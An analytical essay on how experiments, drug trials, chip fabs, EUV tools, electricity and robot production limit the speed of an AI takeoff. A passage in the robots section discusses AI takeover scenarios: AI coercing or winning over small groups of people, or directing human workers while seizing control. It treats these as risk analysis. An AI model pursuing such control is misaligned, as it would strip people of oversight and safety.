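# Physical limits on the speed of an AI takeoff: experiments, chip factories, energy and robots

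## Experiments: how much faster science gets when thinking is cheap

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matches people at most work to AI that has transformed the economy or far exceeds people in ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens, and forecasts range from weeks to decades. The shortest forecasts rely on an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI. This could happen largely inside data centres, with computing power as the main input. Many of the longer forecasts start from the fact that much of what people want from advanced AI, such as medicines, factories, electricity and robots, lies outside data centres. These things take time to make, and it is not obvious how much of that time better thinking would save.

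A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs barely raises output. If millions of expert-level AI systems became available tomorrow, thinking would stop being a bottleneck almost everywhere. In science, the new bottleneck would usually be experiments.

### Returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei tried to work out what would still take time once what he calls powerful AI exists. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and earlier did research in biology and neuroscience. The system he describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone on a task for weeks. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. Millions of copies would run at once, each reading and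 acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei thinks the effect of such a country would fall somewhere between transforming the world in days and adding little. To work out where, he borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, the gain from one more unit of an input. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, and if it has no spare planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and on what timescale.

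Amodei names five things that limit those returns. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. The second is a lack of data in some fields. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is the intrinsic complexity of some systems. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing extends the forecast only slightly. The fourth is the constraints people impose through law, habit and politics. Amodei's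 examples include the legal requirements on clinical trials, and nuclear power, which works but has been held back by regulation or misplaced fear. The fifth is physical law, which sets limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, and expects AI to find ways around more and more of them over time, though never around physical laws. At the start, the country of geniuses has only the existing laboratories, instruments and regulations, but it can then work on the limits themselves. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build an instrument to collect missing data, or help redesign the clinical trial system. In a footnote on the intelligence explosion, Amodei writes that AI will probably build better AI, but with less effect than people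 might imagine, because inputs other than intelligence will run short.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

From this, Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, though he calls this a guess. The next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would then happen in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI first exists.

The guess depends on Amodei's estimate that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more intelligence would greatly speed up such discoveries, for several reasons. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. They often come long after they become possible. Biologists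 knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize it could be a general editing tool. Many began as small, unpromising projects, so a lack of money does not seem to have held them back. He also believes most of them do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many at once.

The CRISPR history is good evidence that useful ideas go unused, but weaker evidence that smarter researchers would find them quickly. In hindsight, it is easy to overlook the other ideas that looked just as promising in 1995 and would have failed in the laboratory. If there were many of those, smarter researchers would still have to run experiments to tell the good ideas from the bad ones. Amodei's figures of one discovery a year and half of all progress are also his own estimates, not based on a count.

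He is much less optimistic about going faster still. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though both are roughly hundredfold speed-ups. A made-up project shows why the two are different.

Suppose a project today takes 3 years of thinking and 7 one-year experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. The project's length is the thinking time divided by the speed-up in thinking, plus the number of experiments in sequence times the length of each. The figures below are illustrative.

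| Change | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Total (years) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 10 | – |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.03 | 7 | 7.03 | 1.4 times |
| Also, better design cuts the experiments to 2 | 0.03 | 2 | 2.03 | 4.9 times |
| Or, all 7 experiments can run at once | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 | 9.7 times |

Even if thought were infinitely fast, the second row would still take 7 years. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the experiments column, so people who disagree about the speed of science after powerful AI mostly disagree about how many experiments AI can eliminate, run in parallel or replace with simulation.

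The same arithmetic limits projects that build on each other more than projects that can run in parallel. With enough laboratories, a country of geniuses could start a thousand seven-year projects on its first day and finish them all in year eight. But a seven-year project that needed the results of one of those could not finish before year fifteen. If good design cuts each project to 2.03 years, four successive projects fit into a decade, but none fits into a single year, however many run in parallel. Amodei describes this as an unavoidable delay with "massive parallelism" possible on top of it. His forecast requires most major discoveries to be independent, as he thinks they are. It also requires either enough laboratories to pursue them all or AI that chooses experiments well enough to need fewer.

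### How firm are the limits?

Some readers of the essay thought Amodei was far too confident that the limits would hold. They pointed out that AI need not stop at the level of a Nobel laureate. Many more systems, each well beyond that level, could put more intellectual work into a single obstacle, such as the slowness of animal testing, than all of civilisation has so far put into any subject. These readers doubted that anyone could know in advance that such an effort would find no way round the obstacle. Capable robots alone might make experiments ten times faster than working through human hands.

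This seems right as a point about confidence, since Amodei gives examples of limits but no method for measuring how firm each one is. He does not claim that they are immovable, though, and he is hardly timid, since he is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade. Workarounds will probably also arrive slowly, because a shortcut in biology usually has to be checked against the slow procedure it replaces. Before a blood test can replace a year of lung measurements, researchers have to show that it predicts those measurements, which takes at least one more slow trial unless earlier trials recorded the right data.

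Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that the geniuses would be geniuses at all if they developed in a data centre. He argues that people get good at things through practice, and that real problems to practise on come only from "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". For most tasks, AI companies have text that describes the work but no record of anybody doing it. Programming is the exception, because the work itself is text. Teaching models to learn from fewer examples will not help where there are no examples. Reed thinks simulation will not help either, because an AI cannot grade itself on a skill it does not yet understand, and information about what buyers in a market want does not exist until they buy. He compares the isolated AI to himself before a game of Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He prepares for weeks, but by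 about the fifth minute his plan has almost no bearing on events.

If Reed is right, the physical world slows progress both when AI acquires a skill and when it applies that skill. In the made-up project, the three years of thinking would not shrink to eleven days until AI systems had worked through many such projects. Reed's case is strongest for business and politics, where other people's reactions decide what works. It is weaker for laboratory science, where a model can tell fairly clearly from an instrument reading whether it was right. There, a model can practice as fast as results come back, so the pace again depends on how long experiments take.

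The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar worry with Amodei in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that models already apply much of what they learn from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He put 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years. His small remaining fundamental doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as making a scientific discovery like CRISPR. The 2024 biology forecast depends on discoveries of that kind, so the doubt applies to it too.

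Amodei's view of the physical limits has hardly changed. He told Patel that he expected a "soft takeoff", steep but smooth, and that AI would spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology "but not infinitely fast". When asked, in effect, how long after the arrival of powerful AI the world would have its cures, he listed manufacture, regulatory approval and delivery as the steps that follow discovery. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, he said, and the campaign to eradicate polio is still going on after fifty years of vaccine. So he now gives more weight to adoption than he did in 2024. He also gives more weight to AI's part in building AI, and expects AI to improve faster than he once did. *The Adolescence of Technology*, another of his 2026 essays, repeats his old definition of powerful AI, including the proviso that the response time of the physical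 world may hold it back. It adds that AI already speeds up Anthropic's own research substantially and might build its successors without help in one or two years.

### Mathematics, an automated laboratory and a drug trial

The year 2026 supplied some evidence on all this, from fields that differ mainly in how long nature takes to answer a question.

Researchers in mathematics, unlike those in biology, can often test an idea without touching the physical world, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes at the start. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a full year was four. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific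 understanding* (October 2026) presents one of the results, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it existed in a form that a computer can check line by line. Without experiments to slow it, a field can move at more than ten times its old pace, so the view that superhuman thinking would add little looks untenable for work of this kind. This doesn't settle the argument about laboratories between Amodei, his more impatient critics and Reed, because all of them would have more or less predicted it. Even Reed would have, since a proof, like a program, consists entirely of text.

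In the best-measured case so far, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs by remote control. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which means making proteins in a mixture of molecular machinery taken out of cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while robots mixed the liquids, incubated them and measured the output. The test protein glows, so instruments could read the yield directly. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* reports a cost per gram of protein 40% below the previous best and 27% more protein per litre. The final cost was $422 per gram, according to R&D World, which implies that the previous best was about $700.

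The way the work was organised matters more for speed than the saving does. According to Blotnick's *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*, the system tried 36,000 experimental conditions in only six successive rounds, or about 6,000 per round. R&D World gives the duration as six months, which makes one round per month. A language model needs hours at most to analyse a batch of results, so presumably most of each month went on physical work, supplies and getting the equipment to work. A model that thought a hundred times faster would have saved very little time. Faster robots might have saved a good deal, and so might a model clever enough to reach the same recipe in three rounds.

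The project was also close to ideal for automation, because the reaction was quick, the product glowed and there was a single number to improve. It shows that AI can run the whole cycle of design, test and revision in such a setting, but we can't tell from the 40% fall in cost how much sooner the result came than it would have from a good human team. Other automated laboratories have similar limits. ChemCrow, a language model with 18 chemistry tools attached, planned and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of such systems, finds that they automate parts of the experimental cycle inside a bounded apparatus and "do not establish an unattended general scientist". Language models make laboratory machinery easier to direct, but somebody still has to build machinery that can handle the samples,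 and even when every instrument is connected, the machines may be capable of only a narrow range of movements.

Human trials are among the slowest experiments. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to choose the protein that the drug blocks. On 9 September, the company announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says that AI gets the company from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico identified the target protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. Even if faster thinking now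 made the discovery stage instant, it would save at most 18 months of those nearly eleven years.

The schedule that Proffitt reports for the trial allows a rough accounting of the other limits.

| Stage | Planned time | What mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 months, to November 2028 | Number of hospitals, patients willing to join |
| Treating the last patient, first results | 13 months, to December 2029 | 52 weeks on the drug or placebo |
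| Preparing the application | 3 months, to March 2030 | Analysis and paperwork |
| Regulatory review | 6 months, to September 2030 | The regulator |

Only one of these rows, the year on the drug, is strictly biological. Enrolment takes up more than half of the four years, because the plan has about 50 sites and each will recruit roughly one patient every four months. More sites would shorten enrolment but cost more, and AI that found suitable patients in medical records would shorten it too. AI could also draft the application in days. If, again as an illustration, enrolment fell to three months and everything after the last dose to two, the trial would take 17 months instead of 48, which is 2.8 times as fast. Twelve of those 17 months would be the year on the drug, which better organisation cannot shorten.

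Skipping that year would be rash. In the earlier Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). This is encouraging, but 12 weeks of data cannot show whether the benefit lasts a year in a disease that keeps getting worse, and no existing model of the human body can reliably predict whether it will.

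Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only huge studies can detect the benefit. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. On that basis he allows about one year for the whole process of developing a future drug, with many drugs in progress at once. This seems attainable for infections whose effects appear within weeks. For lung fibrosis, a 52-week trial would use up the whole year and leave no time for paperwork. Ageing, which Zhavoronkov names as the ultimate target of rentosertib, unfolds over decades. Amodei concedes the difficulty with ageing and hopes for reliable biological markers that would give an answer early. Insilico is already trying to get more out of each slow experiment by planning to measure proteins in the Phase 3 patients,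 to learn how the drug acts and which other diseases it might treat.

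## Chip factories and electricity: how fast computing power can grow

AI research is limited mostly by computing power, because its experiments consist of training and testing models. The supply of chips therefore affects the speed of a takeoff by limiting both how many AI systems can work at once and how many experiments researchers can run to improve AI.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and other ways to get more out of the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design work at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines TSMC needs). In the chip production loop, AI and robots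 build and run more chip factories (fabs), along with the mines and suppliers they depend on.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months, to fit new technology into fabs and print chips | 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years, to build fabs | 80% | About 5, with energy captured on Earth |

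An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The growth here is in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by any gain in software efficiency. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and the odds assume that AI has fully automated the work in the loop and that no regulation or conflict interferes. The current type of chip can provide only about two of the six orders of magnitude in chip technology. The rest would require chips that use close to the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

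The odds depend on r, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define as the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. For software, the input is all the research effort to date, and the output is how much research the same chips can do. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before, so it arrives sooner only if the AI workforce has more than doubled in the meantime, which requires r to be above 1. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

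For software, past estimates of r include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden adjusted such figures for new capabilities and for limited computing power, and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, r was recently about 5 counting all research inputs, or about 3 counting only thinking. Further adjustments bring it to about 4, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to fall as chips approach physical limits. For chip production, unless raw materials become much harder to extract, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so r is about 1 before any improvement in the robots themselves.

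The slowest loop is thus the most likely to accelerate eventually, while the fastest, software, has roughly even odds of doing so. If software does accelerate, slow fab construction need not hold back progress at first, because a software explosion could run on existing chips. In one Forethought scenario, a rapid software explosion fades after about three orders of magnitude, and slower growth follows as chips improve and become more numerous. In another, software and chip design are not enough on their own to accelerate progress, which starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up as the number of fabs grows.

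### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop a software explosion

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. If a laboratory's AI workforce grows a hundredfold while its chips stay the same, each researcher can run only a hundredth as many experiments. How much this slows progress depends on how well extra thought can replace extra computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

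The answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. Suppose that in a hypothetical laboratory, thinking has a weight of 60% in research and computing 40%, and thinking grows a hundredfold while computing stays constant. With an elasticity of 1, research goes about 16 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, it goes about 2.5 times as fast, and a further millionfold increase in thinking would add almost nothing.

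In another review, Eth and Davidson allow for this shortage and put r for software between 0.5 and 2. In the simplest version of the model, where all the improved AI goes back into research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months and r stayed at 0.5, the eleventh would take 256 years. If r stayed at 2, the eleventh would take about three days, not counting the time needed to train a new model.

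Past data can't narrow this down much, because AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. Nobody has seen a laboratory multiply its researchers by a hundred without adding computing power. Better researchers would save computing power by catching mistakes before starting an expensive run and by learning more from small models. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, and finding that out takes a large run. The 50% figure seems a reasonable summary of current knowledge. The three loops are not independent chances of an explosion because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, all three would weaken if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research.

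### The arithmetic of EUV tools

More chips would directly relieve the shortage of experiments. Growth in chip production depends heavily on one machine, the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which prints the finest layers of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the clearest estimate of how this affects growth.

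The industry measures AI computing by the electrical power the chips draw. A fab makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, and an advanced wafer goes through an EUV tool many times. Patel starts with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which needs about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory.

| Step | Sum | Result |
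|---|---|---|
| EUV passes for the 3 nm wafers | 55,000 × 20 | 1.1 million |
| Passes including 5 nm and memory wafers | Patel's total | About 2 million |
| Passes per tool per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | About 590,000 |
| Tools needed for a gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
| Tools in use by 2030 | 250–300 now, plus 70 to 100 a year | About 700 |
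| Most AI chips the world could make | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 gigawatts a year |

The 200-gigawatt figure assumes that phones and personal computers get no EUV tools. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of adding a gigawatt a week, which would use only about a quarter of that output. Current production is 20 to 30 gigawatts a year by Patel's count, so reaching 200 by 2030 would mean doubling roughly every 14 to 18 months. Growth becomes harder once AI uses every tool, because chip output can then grow only as fast as the stock of tools. Adding 100 tools a year to a stock of 700 would be 14% growth in the first year and a smaller percentage each year after, so the stock would take seven years to double. The EUV limit therefore allows very fast growth for the next few years, but it would matter much more if the economy were to double every year through the 2030s.

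SemiAnalysis sells this sort of analysis, and a shortage is good for its business. The number of wafers needed per gigawatt is hard for an outsider to check, but the number of tools is easier because ASML publishes its plans.

### Making more tools, and more fabs to put them in

An EUV tool costs $300 million to $400 million and has four main parts. A unit from San Diego makes the light by hitting each droplet of molten tin three times with a laser. The optics, mainly from the German company Carl Zeiss, consist of about 18 mirrors, each with many nearly perfect layers. Two moving stages carry the wafer and the stencil of the chip's design in opposite directions, and have to keep them aligned to within a few nanometres. ASML assembles the tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes months. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people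 at Zeiss work on the optics, all of them highly specialised. More than ten thousand suppliers, counting the suppliers of suppliers, contribute to the machine.

He also gives a less physical reason. Companies along the chain have lived through booms and busts, and until recently few believed the forecasts of AI demand, so they hardly tried to expand. Events since March suggest that this mattered. Patel expected ASML to make 80 tools in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. In July, ASML (2026) said it would ship about 65 standard EUV tools this year and add 30% to its capacity in 2027, and that it was investigating another 30% for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to 85 tools in 2027 and about 110 in 2028, all from existing factory space, according to Benzinga's transcript of the discussion with analysts, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings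 Call* (2026). Stronger orders had brought Patel's 2030 figure forward by about two years.

By October, orders had grown so much that ASML no longer expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to meet all demand, and it was looking for ways to expand further, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). It had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

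These plans raise the ceiling less than one might expect, because the new tools add to a large existing stock. Starting from the middle of Patel's range for existing tools, if ASML makes 110 a year from 2028, there will be about 755 by the end of 2030, enough to make 215 gigawatts of chips a year. If ASML instead kept raising output by 30% every year, there would be about 865 tools, enough for nearly 250 gigawatts.

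The quality of the tools also matters, though Patel left it out for simplicity. According to Benzinga's transcript, ASML expects the 30% increase in tools for 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity, because the newer tools work faster. Upgrades, many of them software, also speed up tools that customers already own. Better chip design could matter even more. Patel puts the performance gap between two Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell, at about twentyfold when they run certain large models at a given speed, although both use the same generation of manufacturing technology. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon where Hopper has one, so the gain per wafer is nearer tenfold. More efficient AI software would multiply that gain. The EUV calculation estimates a limit on the number of chips, but it is little help in predicting how much useful thinking a gigawatt of chips will do in 2030.

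New tools also need a fab to house them. Building one takes two to three years by Patel's estimate, whereas a data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. TSMC is trying hard to build faster. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call, TSMC has nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide. It has just announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. At its second Arizona fab, the building is complete and workers are installing equipment, but volume production will start only in the third quarter of 2027, which is still earlier than originally planned. Robots that could pour concrete day and night would shorten the construction of the building, but they would do less to shorten the nine months or more between completing it and starting volume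 production.

Until recently, TSMC had little experience expanding its capacity quickly. According to a Korean account of the same call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), the company told investors that its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. At 7% a year, capacity doubles in about a decade. TSMC also said that equipment was in tight supply and that it expected the chip shortage to worsen in 2027.

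### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Fabs rely partly on knowledge that exists in people's heads. Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because there is little data on chip specialists' skills to train on. The specialists pass these skills on from master to apprentice and don't work at AI companies.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, takes the point further in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. Cotra replies that companies will train AI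 on this work because automating it would be very profitable, and that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first reply seems strong for the years that matter most to takeoff speed. The engineers will still be there to teach AI systems, or to use them to train new staff, while the fabs keep running. Lee's example is better evidence about whether AI could survive without people than about takeoff speed. Cotra's second reply is harder to assess, because trial and error in a fab requires physical experiments, which cause delays. ASML had EUV light working in some form in the early 2010s and, according to Patel, needed another five to seven years to get the tools into mass production. Patel expects China to have working EUV tools of its own by 2030, but not to be making many.

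### Small in cost, slow to expand

Damon Binder, who has used US industrial data to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, doubts that chips would hold it back. A reader objected that advanced chips are extremely complicated to make and have long lead times, and that it isn't clear that spending a great deal more would shorten them. The reader thought that doubling chip output every year might become the main obstacle to doubling everything else, though perhaps not until the fourth doubling. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the physical capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by devoting more of its production to making chips.

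Binder is right about the share. The three and a half EUV tools needed for a gigawatt of computing power cost about $1.2 billion by Patel's figures, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion, so an economy that badly needed more tools could easily afford them. Binder's assumptions about AI also imply a modest need for chips. He supposes that a server drawing about 12 kilowatts can do the thinking of about 130 workers. One gigawatt could then replace about 11 million people, and a single year's output at Patel's ceiling could replace two billion.

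The reader is right that a cheap input can still limit growth. Its share of total cost reflects how much of it the economy uses now, and a machine with ten thousand suppliers takes time to produce in larger numbers, whatever its price. Binder's data group industries into broad sectors, and he accepts that one of these could hide a chip bottleneck. His estimate of the computing power needed per worker is also uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If AI needed a thousand times as much as he supposes, the same 200 gigawatts would replace only two million people, and the shortage would arrive almost at once. Binder agrees that this could slow growth a great deal, but expects falling costs to fix it before long. If his central estimate is right, the first few doublings look safe from a chip shortage, and the reader's worry applies mainly to later ones.

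### Electricity for data centres

Chips also need power. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The agency thinks growth is limited by delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and developers will not build them all.

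These figures don't fit easily with Patel's. The agency's projected increase equals about 59 gigawatts of constant demand, spread over five years. Patel estimates that the United States alone will add about 20 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, not counting cooling and transmission losses, which raise the power needed by 20% to 30%. Three years at that rate would use up the whole increase if the chips ran all the time. The chips made in a single year at his 2030 ceiling would need more than 2,000 terawatt-hours a year, twice what the agency expects all the world's data centres to use. If its projection is right, the world will not come close to using every EUV tool for AI by 2030.

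Patel thinks power will not be the limit, because buyers of AI chips can afford to overpay for it. An hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs its owner about $1.40, and doubling the price of power would raise that to about $1.50. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, and the waiting lists are long, but he counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Data centres can also run on converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He expects about half of new capacity by the end of the decade to have on-site generators, which avoid the wait for a grid connection. The US grid also has about 200 gigawatts of capacity needed only at peak demand. Batteries could cover the peaks and free that capacity for data centres, though he admits that the regulation would not be easy.

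TSMC's experience supports Patel's view that chips run short before electricity does. Before planning new capacity, the company checks its customers' finances, construction sites and power supply, and it has sent a team to the United States to look at data centres and electricity there. It still finds more demand than it can supply, as 박 reports. TSMC wants investors to believe in that demand, but it also loses money if it builds fabs for chips that customers can't power. The International Energy Agency's projection assumes stated policies, which can change if enough money depends on it. Patel's argument works for data centres because power is a small part of their cost. It applies less well to an economy that is also doubling its steelworks and factories, and Binder finds that power generation is the slowest of the key sectors to expand.

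Patel is more worried about workers, and calls labour a "humongous constraint". The 1.2-gigawatt data centre that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people on site at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, while the United States has about 800,000 electricians. His main solution is for factories in Asia to assemble whole rows of servers, with the wiring and cooling already in place, so that far fewer electricians and plumbers are needed on site. He thinks robots might also start to help, but he isn't counting on them.

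## Robots: what they can do and how many can be built

Robots could relieve the shortage of electricians and builders that worries Dylan Patel, and eventually replace the people who run laboratories and fabs. How soon depends on when robots can do most physical work and how fast factories could then make them. Even if perfect control software appeared tomorrow, there would be few humanoid robots to run it on, because manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025.

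### An AI that could manage without people

The debate in which Timothy B. Lee imagined the fabs losing all their engineers is mainly about what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

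The milestone matters for the risk of an AI takeover because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might need to coerce or win over only a small group. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far soon, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person on site.

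If AI systems still needed human workers, that would protect people better from extinction than from losing control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee can imagine an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype humanoid with all the relevant human abilities and the 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots that would be needed. He bases this partly on how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since,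 but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins held them back. His other example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take. Now the technology works, but Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet.

Cotra replied by asking whether humanoids are not yet useful because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". She leans towards brains, which she thinks were also the problem with self-driving cars. If she is right, advances in AI could quickly make existing robots useful. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI systems that have taken over AI research will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, they could run their own supply chain mainly by installing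 AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

### Bodies or brains

The argument that robots' bodies limit what they can do starts with their hands. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand on the market is advertised as having 17 sensors and another has 94. An average man can lift 40 kilograms with two hands, but the Shadow hand, sold as the most advanced five-fingered robot hand in the world, can carry only 4. Electric motors also work less well as they get smaller, which is a problem for robot fingers.

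Better robot hands would require new materials, such as artificial skin that senses pressure and artificial muscles that contract when a current runs through them. AI could suggest designs, but researchers would still have to build them and wait for some test results, such as whether a skin survives a month of hard use.

A reader of the Inference Magazine article made the good counterargument that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, and a superhuman AI ought to be at least as good at this. The reader recalled a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remote-controlled robot tidying a house. This also suggests a way to separate the two explanations, because if a robot still fails when a skilled person operates it, the body, or the link between person and body, is probably at fault.

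Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose control software for robots, ran a similar test. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers trained it to fold laundry with small, light robots, then tried it on a pair of larger industrial arms for which they had no folding data. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten expert human operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The robot used a grip that differed from the one in its training data and suited the larger arms better.

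On this task the software matched people's first attempts at controlling the robot, but one in five of those human attempts failed. Practice would probably have improved the human score, so the hardware did not cause every failure. Still, Ai and colleagues found these arms harder to operate and less suited to precise grasps than the small robots, so the hardware made some difference.

### Progress in 2026

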